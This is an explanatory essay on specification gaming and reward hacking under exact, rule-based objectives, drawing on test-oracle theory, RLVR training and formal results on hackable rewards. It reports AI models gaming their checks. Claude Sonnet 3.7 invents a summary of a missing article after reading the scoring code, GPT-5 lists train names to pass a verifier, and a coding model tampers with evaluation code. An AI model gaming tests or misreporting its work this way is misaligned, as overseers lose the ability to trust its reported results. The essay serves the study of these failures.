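# Specification gaming with exact objectives and the incompleteness of test oracles

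## What exact objectives and test oracles are

Specification gaming is behaviour by which an AI system scores well on a stated objective without doing what its designers intended. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, compare it to a student who copies a classmate's homework to get the reward for a good mark. Some researchers attribute the problem to learned reward models, which only estimate how good an output is. Others argue that any check covering only part of the intended behaviour leaves room for gaming, even if a computer carries out the check exactly. Software testers have worked since the 1970s on a closely related problem, how to decide whether a program behaved correctly, and their vocabulary is useful for breaking an objective into its parts.

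*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) defines an action as gaming the specification if the model's developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly under an evaluation function. In one of the paper's test settings, a model has to work through a set of small tasks, each described in its own text file, and one of the files is empty. The scoring code checks only that every task has an answer in the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the empty file, read the scoring code, and then scored well by making up a summary of an article it had never seen. No written rule forbade summarising missing articles, but the intended behaviour of a system includes many things that are never written down.

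Specification gaming is usually called reward hacking when the objective is a reward. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that some writers use the term only for what happens during training, while others use it for any exploitation of an evaluation function.

An exact objective is a score computed by a fixed rule or program, with no learned approximation in any part of it. Examples are the scoring code in the empty-file task and a unit test, which runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected value. A learned proxy, by contrast, is a trained model that estimates how good an output is, such as a reward model fitted to human preferences or a language model prompted to act as judge. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that some language-model judges can be made to approve a response consisting of a single colon.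 Exact objectives can also be too lax. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026), which covers two benchmarks for software agents, lists a validator for a record-deletion task that accepts the deletion of unrelated records.

### How reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards works

Exact objectives matter much more than they used to because of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program called the verifier checks each answer and returns the reward. For example, the verifier might give a model 1 if its final answer to an arithmetic problem matches the answer key and 0 if not. The term RLVR comes from Tülu 3, a published recipe for training language models after pretraining, and DeepSeek-R1 made the approach popular.

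Gupta and Joshi set out the training loop. The model, or policy, receives a prompt and samples a group of $G$ responses. The verifier compares each response with a reference (an answer key or a test suite) and returns a reward $r_i$ of 0 or 1. A widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then compares each response with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

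Here $\bar{r}$ is the mean of the group's rewards, $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose the model samples eight responses and two pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing response gets an advantage $A_i$ of about +1.73 and each failing one gets about −0.58. The update makes responses like the two that passed more probable and responses like the six that failed less probable. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

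The objective depends only on the verifier's verdict. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) expresses it as the expected reward, which for a reward of 0 or 1 is the probability that the verifier accepts a response. That probability is the sum of the probability of a correct response and the probability of an "accepted error", a response that satisfies the verifier but fails the intended task. Training maximises the sum, regardless of how it divides between the two. A policy that is correct 60% of the time and produces accepted errors 10% of the time scores 0.70. A policy that is correct 20% of the time and produces accepted errors 55% of the time scores 0.75, so the objective ranks it higher.

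### Two meanings of "exact"

The word "exact" can mean that a program computes the score without error, or that the score is identical to what the designer wants. These meanings are easy to confuse, and Gupta and Joshi think that people working on RLVR often confuse them. Their example is PRIME, a training method whose description includes the claim that exact matching against an answer is unhackable.

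Their example of the difference is a checker that compares answers as strings. Because "1/2" and "0.5" are different strings, the checker rejects one when the key has the other. It has compared the strings correctly, but the result is mathematically wrong because the two numbers are equal.

The two meanings do coincide in some specially built settings. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar V and Gandhudi (2026) wrote authorization policies (rules about who may do what) as executable programs over 124,416 possible contexts, few enough for a computer to list every minimal set of reasons sufficient for each decision. With this list, which most tasks people care about lack, a program can work out how faithful a model's cited reasons are to the policy. If that is what one means by faithfulness, the computed quantity is the intended one, and the experimenters can compare it with the flawed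 verifiers they also train on.

In the discussion under the LessWrong copy of *Specification gaming*, a co-author places the difficulties at separate levels. Capturing the human concept of a task in a reward function is a design problem. Even a reward function that captured the concept perfectly would need an implementation that rests on correct assumptions about the environment and that the agent cannot tamper with. An exact objective, in the sense of a fixed, unlearned rule, guarantees neither. It has the benefit of ruling out estimation errors, but the rule may still compute the wrong thing.

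### Test oracles

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) divides a test into four parts: an input, the program under test, the output, and the oracle, which decides whether the output is correct. For example, a leap-year function returns "false" for 1900. To confirm that this is correct, the oracle needs some source for the rule that years divisible by 100 are leap years only if they are also divisible by 400. For most real programs, it takes a lot of work to determine the right answers in advance, and testers call this the oracle problem.

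William Howden introduced the term "test oracle" in 1978. In a 1981 text, which the tester Michael Bolton quotes on his site DevelopSense, Howden described an oracle as an "external mechanism which can be used to check test output for correctness". He counted tables, hand-calculated values, simulated results and informal requirements as oracles. Bolton dislikes the emphasis on correctness because a correct output can still have a problem. For example, a calculator may return 4 for 2 + 2 but display it in white on a white background. Testers can also often tell that a result is wrong without knowing the right one, as with a cosine of 4.2, which is impossible for any angle. Bolton therefore wants testers to use oracles to recognise problems, and to give little weight to a pass.

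The standard formal definitions are those of Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015), in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*. Testing, on their account, consists of stimuli applied to a system and observations of its responses, both in a broad sense. A stimulus may be an explicit input or the contents of a database; an observation may be a returned value, the running time or the heat given off. A test oracle $D$ is a partial function from sequences of such test activities to true or false. "Partial" means that the oracle need not have a verdict on everything. Alongside it they define a ground truth $G$, an imaginary oracle that has a verdict on everything and is always right. Outside trivial cases nobody can know $G$, but it gives the other definitions something to refer to. For a test activity sequence $a$:

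- $D$ is *sound* if $D(a) \Rightarrow G(a)$: whatever the oracle accepts is correct.
- $D$ is *complete* if $G(a) \Rightarrow D(a)$: whatever is correct, the oracle accepts.

Barr and colleagues add that test oracles cannot in general be both.

Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl (2011), in *Programs, Tests, and Oracles*, had already given matching definitions for a particular program $p$, test $t$ and specification $s$. Their specification is idealised: it represents the true requirements, which may differ from those in a requirements document. They write $o(t,p)$ when the oracle passes the program on the test, and $corr_t(t,p,s)$ when the program meets the specification on that test. The oracle is complete if $corr_t(t,p,s) \Rightarrow o(t,p)$, sound if $o(t,p) \Rightarrow corr_t(t,p,s)$, and perfect if it is both.

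Soundness in this sense guarantees only that a program that passes is correct on the tests that have run. Staats and colleagues remark that oracles are rarely sound in practice, since an oracle might observe only some of a program's outputs and would miss any fault in the rest. Test writers usually aim for completeness, but they sometimes miss that too. For example, an oracle that expects exactly 1⅓ would fail a program for returning 1.3334, even where that is accurate enough.

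A verifier in RLVR is an oracle whose verdict becomes a number, and its two kinds of mistake line up with the two definitions.

| | Output does the intended task | Output fails the intended task |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepts | correct acceptance | accepted error (the oracle is unsound) |
| Verifier rejects | false rejection (the oracle is incomplete) | correct rejection |

The word "incomplete" means different things for objectives and oracles. People naturally call an objective incomplete when it leaves part of the intended behaviour unchecked. In testing terms, the oracle of such an objective is unsound, because it accepts some wrong behaviour. An oracle is incomplete when it rejects some correct behaviour, so the oracle of an incomplete objective may well be complete. The easiest way to get a complete oracle is to accept everything, and Staats and colleagues faulted Gourlay's earlier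 formal framework for allowing that oracle. Moya and colleagues build their analysis on a verifier that accepts every correct response and some wrong ones, which makes it a complete but unsound oracle for an incomplete objective.

Some real verifiers are more sound than complete, and others are more complete than sound. According to Gupta and Joshi, rule-based checkers of mathematical answers have a precision of at least 0.99, meaning that nearly everything they accept is right, but their average recall, the share of right answers that they accept, is only 0.86 to 0.93. They are therefore close to sound but noticeably incomplete. However, soundness can only be judged against a stated intended behaviour, and here the ground truth concerns only the final answer. If the designer also wants valid reasoning, accepting a right answer reached through a faulty argument becomes an error, and the same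 checker is considerably less sound.

Bolton's cosine check can identify a result of 4.2 as wrong, but it can't determine whether a result of 0.3 is right. A tester can leave the second result undecided, but a training loop needs a number for every response. A verifier built from such checks will normally return 1 whenever no check has failed, so a response with no detected fault has the same effect on the model as one known to be correct.

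Barr and colleagues sort oracles by where they come from:

- A *specified* oracle judges behaviour against a formal specification.
- A *derived* oracle rests on some other artefact, such as documentation, an earlier version of the program, or relations that must hold between several of its runs (metamorphic relations).
- An *implicit* oracle relies on general knowledge that certain events, such as crashes, are nearly always faults.
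- A *human* oracle is a person who inspects the behaviour when nothing automatic is available.

A language model that judges an output from its own knowledge fits none of these classes. Mughal and Bilal had to add one for it when they reviewed 83 studies of language models that write oracles or act as them.

### A running example: merging two sorted lists

A program must merge two sorted lists of numbers into one sorted list. Given [1, 3, 3] and [2, 5], it should return [1, 2, 3, 3, 5]. Suppose the verifier checks that the output is sorted and that its length is the sum of the input lengths. Both checks are exact, since a few lines of code can compute them without error. The oracle is also complete because every correct merge passes.

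The lists [0, 0, 0, 0, 0] and [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] also pass, because both are sorted and have five elements. Both are wrong, although the second looks more plausible. If the elements are digits from 0 to 9, the verifier accepts all 2,002 sorted lists of length five for this input, although only one is the right answer. Testing the program on more inputs would not help, because a function that adds up the two lengths and returns that many zeros passes on every pair of lists.

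*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs by selection, describes a very similar case. It involved GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by evolving patches. The researchers gave it a buggy sorting program, with tests that measured whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because nothing in an empty list is out of order. The length check in the merge example would have caught this program, though it does not catch the zeros.

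The two checks don't test whether the output contains the same elements as the two inputs together, each as often as it occurs there. Mathematicians call a collection that records how often each element occurs, but not the order, a multiset. *Proof-Based Synthesis of Sorting Algorithms Using Multisets in Theorema* (2019) specifies merging by two conditions: the output is sorted, and its multiset is the union of the inputs' multisets, with repetitions added up. *A bargain for mergesorts* (2024) states the missing property as a formal lemma, that the merge of two lists is a permutation of the two lists joined end to end. Neither condition is enough alone; for example, the joined lists [1, 3, 3, 2, 5] have the right elements in the wrong order. Together, the two conditions allow exactly one list of numbers, which makes the length check redundant.

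Even careful people sometimes check only the length of a sorted list. *Permission-Based Separation Logic for Multithreaded Java Programs* (2014) contains a formal proof that a mergesort program is memory safe (it never follows a reference to an invalid location) and that the sorted list is as long as the input. Those are real guarantees, but a memory-safe program that returned an equally long list of zeros would satisfy both. Even with the multiset condition, a specification of sorting fully determines the output only for plain numbers. If the lists hold records sorted by date, two records with the same date can come out in either order, and a user may care which comes first. *A bargain for mergesorts* treats keeping such records in their original order as a further property, called stability, and proves it separately.

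## Does reward hacking need a learned proxy?

The merge checker has no learned part, yet a function that returns only zeros passes it. Many people who train language models still treat reward hacking mainly as a weakness of learned reward models, and they have practical experience to support this view.

### The case against learned reward models

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used both exact and learned objectives to train its V3 model. For mathematics problems with a definite result, the model had to put its final answer in a box so that a rule could check it. For programming problems, the reward came from running the code on test cases. A learned reward model scored the rest, such as creative writing. The company used rules wherever it could because it considered rule-based validation "resistant to manipulation or exploitation".

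*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained its reasoning models. The first, R1-Zero, learned from two equally weighted rule-based rewards, one for a correct answer and one for the required format. The team did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found them prone to hacking in large-scale training and because retraining them takes a lot of computing power. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The final R1 model did need learned reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. But in the second stage of reinforcement learning, the team used the preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because it had found that longer training against them could lead to reward hacking.

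Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a reward model on people's preferences and then trains a language model to score well on it. Past some point, the score keeps rising while the quality of the answers falls. In the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert calls this over-optimisation and considers it "fundamental and unavoidable" in RLHF because the reward is a learned model, whereas the reward functions of older reinforcement learning are meant to capture the world fully. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, similarly ranks learned verifiers below executable ones because a verifier that is itself a model can be gamed, and describes the soundness of learned verifiers as "empirical rather than guaranteed". However, an executable verifier is not guaranteed to be sound either, unless its rule covers everything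 intended.

### Karpathy's two reasons

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2024) illustrated the contrast in *RLHF is just barely RL* by imagining a Go program trained the way companies train chatbots. People would compare board positions and pick the ones that looked better, a neural network would learn to imitate their choices, and the Go program would learn to reach positions that the network scored highly. Karpathy expected this to fail for two reasons. First, looking good is the wrong target, since the aim in Go is to win. Second, and much worse in his view, training would quickly find adversarial examples, which are positions unlike any in the network's training data that get a very high score without being good.

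Only the adversarial examples depend on learning. They arise where the network departs from the human judgements it was trained to imitate, so a fixed rule, which isn't trained to imitate anything, has none. The wrong target is a problem whenever the objective differs from the intended one, whether or not it was learned. Suppose a few lines of code rewarded a Go program for each stone it captured. The count would always be accurate, but a player who chases captures can lose the game. A network that imitated human judgement perfectly on every possible board would have no adversarial examples, but it would still reward losing positions that look good to people.

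Lambert's examples of over-optimisation include both problems. Some language models learn to repeat rare tokens (word fragments) because a quirk of the reward model raises the score. A better-trained reward model might not make this estimation error. Other language models learn to write long, confident answers that are no more helpful. If human raters prefer such answers, a reward model that accurately reproduces their preferences will also score those answers higher.

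In a post quoted by Willison (2024), Karpathy asks how anyone could give an objective reward for summarising an article or rewriting Java code in Python. By April 2026, in remarks quoted by Willison (2026), he was attributing the rapid progress of coding agents partly to "explicit reward functions that are verifiable", such as whether unit tests pass. The rules of Go define a win, so a program that applies them correctly settles who won. Passing unit tests is less closely tied to good software, because a test suite checks only some inputs and some properties of the results. Passing the tests can therefore be the wrong target even though there is no reward model to fool.

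### Gaming with hand-written rewards

Researchers met the wrong-target problem before it was common to learn rewards from human feedback. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people would say the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the score, which the game's own code computes, rewards hitting targets along the route. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who wrote the post, had assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The agent instead found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

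By 2020 Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 examples of specification gaming. In one from 2017, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. They suggest that a fuller specification would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Both additions are hand-written rules that change what the reward covers but leave it as exact as before.

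The 2020 collection also includes examples with learned rewards. In one, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to hover between the ball and the camera, which fooled the people whose feedback trained its reward model. But Krakovna and colleagues treat learned reward models as only one cause of specification gaming, alongside badly designed hand-written rewards and simulator bugs.

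In 2016, OpenAI's suggested remedies for the CoastRunners problem included human demonstrations and human feedback, so learning from people looked like a possible fix for incomplete hand-written rewards. OpenAI warned in the same post that a neural network used to extrapolate a reward could itself have adversarial examples. Learned reward models are therefore unlikely to be the origin of reward hacking, though they may cause more of it today.

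### The argument from omission

The opposing view can be put as an argument with three premises, none of which mentions learning:

1. The check leaves out part of the intended behaviour.
2. Some behaviour that the system can produce passes the check and fails the part left out.
3. Training finds such behaviour, and the objective gives no reason to prefer an honest solution.

If all three hold, training rewards gaming and makes it more likely. Moya and colleagues summarise a related theoretical result, that improving a proxy reward can reduce the intended reward when the proxy omits relevant attributes.

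Whether a check omits a requirement is a factual question, and a single counterexample can settle it, as the list of zeros did for the merge checker. Part of the second premise is then a matter of logic. If the omitted requirement does not follow from the ones checked, some conceivable output must satisfy those and violate it. Omitting a requirement that does follow from the others is harmless, so a merge checker that compares order and contents, for example, does not need a separate length check.

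Logic guarantees only that such an output is conceivable, though, and whether a particular system can produce it is an empirical question. Beren (2026) makes this point about Go in *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design*. Even "win this game of Go" depends on a computer that could in theory be hacked, but that route may be so far from ordinary play that training effectively never reaches it. But an agent trained to break into computer systems already has the skills to break out of its own test environment.

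An accepted error earns the same reward as a correct answer, so the objective does not favor honesty. Beren notes that a verifier that checks only the final answer cannot distinguish an answer worked out honestly from one taken from another company's stolen answer key. But what a model learns also depends on which responses it samples, because reinforcement learning can reinforce only those. Earlier training may have made honest solutions much more probable at the start.

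Suppose a model games a task once in 10,000 responses. With groups of eight, about one group in 1,250 contains a gamed response. If the other seven responses fail, the gamed one gets an advantage of about +2.65 under the advantage formula. If six of the other seven pass honestly, the gamed response and each honest pass get only about +0.38. All else equal, a model should therefore learn to game most easily on tasks where honest success is rare. On an impossible task, gaming is the only way to get any reward. Beren thinks tasks of this kind, with necessary files missing, partly caused a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into outside services.

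Training does not always find the loophole. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes many attempts to train models to hack exploitable verifiers in coding environments. The researchers varied the mix of exploits, the training settings and whether the model got feedback on a first attempt. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt explicitly told them to look for hacks. Krakovna and colleagues had pointed out that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution that a poorer one would miss, so a negative result with one set of models may not carry over to stronger ones.

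Helff, Delfosse and colleagues found gaming much more readily in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026). They gave language models descriptions of toy trains and asked for a logical rule that separates the eastbound trains from the westbound ones, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The verifier was a program that checked whether the rule labeled each of those trains correctly. Some models just listed the eastbound trains by name, which passed this check. To detect this, the researchers wrote a stricter check that first renames all the trains and cars, so that a list of names fails but a real rule still works.

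Only the models trained with RLVR, including GPT-5, produced such lists. They produced 458 in the harder ten levels of the benchmark and 40 in the easier ten, which fits the calculation above. GPT-5-mini produced none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high.

These comparisons involve models that differ in many ways, so Helff and colleagues also trained two identical base models with the same recipe and changed only the verifier. With the label check, a gap between the reward and the stricter score opened partway through training and kept widening, while the gap stayed near zero with the renaming check. Both verifiers were fixed programs that differed only in what they covered. This result shows that reward hacking does not need a learned proxy, although an experiment on one family of logic puzzles cannot show how common the problem is elsewhere. Verma (2026), in *What Broke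 & Why*, a practitioner's book about training against programs such as unit tests and exact-match checks, mentions a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

Trying to exploit a possible loophole does not always earn more reward. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) reviewed a coding model's behaviour in an environment after the team had removed some obvious leaks, such as later commits that contained the fix. Overall, about 60% of the model's attempts passed. The model overfitted to visible tests in 30% of attempts and tampered with the evaluation code in 8%, but only 52% and 41% of these attempts passed, respectively. It retrieved a ready-made solution in 4% of attempts, and 72% of those passed. These figures are correlations, and a model might tamper more often when a task is already going badly, but they suggest that the reward favoured some shortcuts much more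 than others.

### Three objections

A defender of exact objectives can fairly say that an objective which leaves something out was never exact, but this changes the claim. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports on a model that learned to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier proves whether a program meets its formal specification. Some specifications required too little. Others included a helper function that already did the whole job, and the model could get full reward by returning it. The paper describes the reward as "correct relative to the specification", but the specification was too weak.

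If "exact" means that the score is identical to what the designer wants, then by definition nobody can game an exact objective, and the Dafny reward was not exact. But under that definition, a program computing the score is not enough to make an objective exact, and the designer would have to show separately that the program checks everything they want. DeepSeek's confidence in rule-based validation was about rules in general, including test cases for code. If "exact" covers all such rules, the claim of immunity is false. This objection does not refute a more modest reading of DeepSeek's phrase, that rules resist manipulation better than learned models do.

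The Qwen Team holds that every verifier is only a proxy for human intent, and it calls reward hacking "an inevitable consequence of sustained optimization towards an imperfect objective". But if every objective omits something, then omissions alone would lead us to expect gaming everywhere and could not explain why some objectives are gamed much more than others.

The other two premises give the argument its content. Go and a hacking exercise both have imperfect objectives, but the loopholes are much easier to reach in the hacking exercise. Omissions also differ in size, and the one in the merge checker was large. The argument also makes testable predictions. Adding the missing requirement to a check should reduce gaming even if the check was already a program, as it did in the train experiment. Replacing a learned verifier with a program that has the same omission should leave that route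 to gaming open. "Inevitable" seems too strong to me for any particular system, because it assumes that the system can reach a loophole and that training will find it.

The most practical objection is that exact checks still make gaming rarer, even if they do not prevent it. This is plausible because a fixed rule has no adversarial examples of the kind that worried Karpathy, and some direct evidence supports it. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), models trained on mathematics problems hacked a verifier that researchers had fine-tuned for the job, while training against a rule-based verifier remained stable. But the opposite happened in experiments by Arunkumar V and Gandhudi, where a hand-written formula led to gaming and a language-model judge did no harm.

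DeepSeek's experience is harder to interpret than these experiments because the company used rules and reward models for different tasks. It used rules to score mathematics and code, where right answers are fairly easy to define, and reward models to score open-ended requests, where they are harder to define. Some of the difference in hacking may therefore come from the tasks. Replacing a learned judge with a program can also change what the objective covers. According to the Qwen Team, unit tests are relatively robust but cover only a small part of what the user wants, while language-model judges cover more of it but are easier for a strong model to exploit. A designer who switches from a judge to unit tests may remove many estimation errors but omit requirements that the judge covered.

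### What remains in dispute

Much of the disagreement is about terminology. Lambert mostly uses "proxy" for a learned reward model's score, while the Qwen Team also uses it for unit tests. The two meanings of "exact" add to the confusion.

To measure how much gaming comes from estimation errors and how much from omissions, for a given task and amount of training, researchers would need to compare a program with a learned verifier that is meant to check the same requirements on the same task, so that only the estimation errors differ. They would also need to test models of different strengths, since a stronger model may easily find a loophole that a weak one never finds.

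## What theory says about objectives that omit something

A mathematical model can assume a score with no estimation errors, which isolates the effect of the omission. Suppose a worker divides ten units of effort between two qualities of a piece of work, and a program measures one quality perfectly but does not measure the other. If the worker spends $x$ units on the measured quality and $y$ on the unmeasured one, their levels are $\sqrt{x}$ and $\sqrt{y}$, and the true value of the work is $\sqrt{x} + \sqrt{y}$. Because of the square roots, each extra unit of effort spent on a quality adds less than the one before.

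| Effort $(x, y)$ | Measured score $\sqrt{x}$ | True value $\sqrt{x} + \sqrt{y}$ |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 9) | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| (5, 5) | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| (8, 2) | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| (10, 0) | 3.16 | 3.16 |

A worker who starts at (1, 9) and pursues the score also raises the true value until the split is even. Moving from (5, 5) to (10, 0) then raises the score from 2.24 to 3.16 but lowers the true value from 4.47 to 3.16. The loss arises because the score omits $y$ and because effort spent on $x$ is no longer available for $y$. The example has no noise and no learned proxy.

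If $x$ can never exceed $y$ and the other assumptions stay the same, the highest score the worker can reach is at (5, 5). That is also the best split, so omitting $y$ from the score no longer causes a loss. Some real qualities are linked this way. For example, a program can't return the right answer on more inputs than it handles without crashing.

### Hackable pairs of rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when improving one reward could make another worse. They write $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for the expected total reward of a policy $\pi$ under two reward functions. The pair is *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

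$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises the first reward and lowers the second, as the move from (5, 5) to (10, 0) does.

In the paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, the pair of true and proxy rewards is unhackable, because the kitchen can never outweigh a difference in the other two rooms. If the proxy counts only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more proxy reward than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, even though the owner would prefer to have those two rooms clean.

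This omission is safe only if the robot must either clean a room or not. Suppose it can also decide by tossing a coin. Cleaning only the attic, and only on heads, has an expected value of 0.5 under both the two-room proxy and the owner's reward. Always cleaning only the kitchen has a value of 0 under the proxy and 1 under the owner's reward. The two-room proxy is now hackable too, because switching from always cleaning the kitchen to cleaning the attic on heads raises the proxy reward and lowers the owner's.

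Skalse and colleagues prove a general version for environments with finitely many states and actions. If a set of policies contains an open set, any two reward functions that are unhackable and non-trivial on the whole set are equivalent on it. A reward function is non-trivial if it does not give every policy in the set the same value, and two reward functions are equivalent if they rank all the policies in the set identically. A set is open if, for each policy in it, it also contains every policy with slightly different action probabilities. The paper's abstract leaves out the equivalent pairs, which makes the result sound stronger than it is.

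The proof relies on the fact that a policy's expected reward is the sum of how often it takes each action in each state (with later visits discounted), weighted by the reward for that action. If two rewards weight these visits in really different ways, some small change in behaviour raises one sum and lowers the other, and a small enough change stays within an open set of policies. The theorem also covers the set of all policies within any fixed distance of the best proxy score, so considering only good policies does not avoid the problem.

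This matters in RLVR when a verifier accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. If each policy gives one fixed answer to a single prompt, the pair of true reward and verifier reward is unhackable, because an accepted wrong answer gets the same reward as a correct one. But a language model samples its answers, and the pair is hackable over the two policies compared earlier, because the less accurate policy had the higher score.

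The theorem does not strictly apply to language models. A model has far fewer adjustable weights than there are possible prompts and responses, so its policies do not fill an open set. But the same reasoning applies to the weights. Unless the same direction of change in the weights increases both rewards fastest, some small adjustment raises one reward and lowers the other.

The results are more favorable for finite sets of policies. Skalse and colleagues originally stated that such a set always allows a safe proxy if at least two of its policies differ in their visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by also requiring that the visit counts not all lie on one line. This rules out sets of only two policies, where a second non-trivial reward either ranks the policies the same way as the first, which makes it equivalent, or the opposite way, which makes the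 two rewards hackable. With the extra condition, every reward function has a non-trivial partner that is unhackable with it but not equivalent to it. For example, if the true reward ranks three policies A, B and C in that order, a proxy that ranks A first and ties B with C is safe. The theorem guarantees only that such a proxy exists, so it does not show that a particular test suite is safe.

Skalse and colleagues stress that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition counts a pair of policies even if the loss is tiny or training would never move from one to the other. It is also symmetric, so it counts behaviour with low proxy reward and high true reward. Their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes, which they consider very unlikely. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that we cannot infer from hackability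 whether the trained policy will be beneficial or harmful.

Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a narrower definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. It covers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. Whether a proxy is hackable therefore depends heavily on the choice of reference. In the effort example, maximising the score produces less true value than splitting all ten units evenly, but more than a lazy worker at (2, 2), whose true value is 2.83.

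According to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), maximising a proxy can lead to reward hacking if the proxy scores a bad output strictly higher than the best one, as in the effort example. A 0-or-1 verifier that accepts every correct answer never meets this condition, because an error can at most tie with the best output.

### How much an omission can cost

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a designer who cares about $L$ attributes of the world but gives an AI agent a proxy that depends on only $J < L$ of them. The agent knows the values of the proxy attributes exactly. Their main assumptions are:

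- The designer's utility is continuous and rises with every attribute.
- A resource constraint limits which states are possible, and every attribute uses up some of the resource.
- Each attribute has a lowest possible value.
- The proxy rises with each attribute that it includes, and the agent eventually pushes it as high as it can go.

If the world settles into a final state under these assumptions, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest value. If one were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a proxy attribute. This would increase the agent's score, so the state would not be final. The effort example ends at (10, 0) for the same reason.

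A further result assumes a technical condition called compactness, which roughly means that pushing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns in every attribute can produce this condition. Under compactness, optimising the proxy eventually takes the designer's utility to or below any given level, however low, provided that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

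The paper's example is a system that recommends content. The designer cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. If no attribute can fall below zero, utility is highest when each attribute is 5, for a total of 20. A system that maximises a proxy, the sum of ad revenue and engagement quality, raises both to about 7.07 and leaves the others at zero, for a total of about 14.1. The paper's plots show utility rising at first and then falling below its starting level, whichever two attributes the proxy includes.

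In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth objects to the compactness condition because the result predicts a loss only when an omitted attribute can fall far enough, and often it can't. In the effort example, $y$ stops at zero, so the lazy worker at (2, 2) improves from 2.83 to 3.16 by pursuing the score. The condition also excludes any utility function with a lowest possible value, though proxies can fail with such functions too.

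Neth suggests a more direct condition, which is that some omitted attribute starts above its minimum and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the starting state. When this holds, fully optimising the proxy always leaves the designer worse off than at the start. In the effort example, the highest true value possible with $y = 0$ is 3.16, so the condition holds for every starting point with some effort on $y$ and a true value above 3.16. This seems to me the more useful result for someone designing a verifier, because it gives them a concrete question to ask: would the work be worse than it is now if the unchecked part were as bad as possible?

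Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell derive two remedies, and a combination of them:

- *Leave the omitted attributes unchanged.* If the agent cannot alter them, any gain in a suitable proxy is a gain in utility. The lazy worker who must keep $y$ at 2 can still raise $x$ to 8, for a true value of 4.24.
- *Update the proxy.* The designer rewards the attributes that currently add most utility for the resources they use, and changes the proxy or stops the agent when this is no longer so. From (2, 8), rewarding $x$ is safe until the split is even. This guarantee requires an agent that does not waste resources and does not move too far between updates.
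- *Do both.* The designer keeps rewarding the most and least valuable attributes at the margin while the agent holds the others fixed. With some further assumptions about the shape of the utility and constraint functions, this leads to the best possible state.

A software benchmark can use a version of the first remedy by checking that everything outside the task stays the same. For example, a validator for deleting a record could compare the rest of the database before and after. This is much harder for qualities that nobody can list or measure. Neth makes the same criticism of changing the proxy, since the designer would have to know how much each attribute matters in each state, and would then hardly need a proxy. Neth more modestly suggests stopping when the true value starts to fall, which requires only a sense of whether things are getting better or worse.

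Including every attribute is not sufficient either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) considers proxies that rise with everything people care about but trade the attributes off differently than people do. In one example, an agent running a restaurant has accurate figures for meals served and customer satisfaction, and with some weightings it gives up satisfaction completely to serve more meals. In the effort example, a score of $3\sqrt{x} + \sqrt{y}$ covers both qualities, but its maximum is at (9, 1), where the true value is 4.00, below the possible 4.47. Cross and colleagues note that they have shown only that such harmful proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce one.

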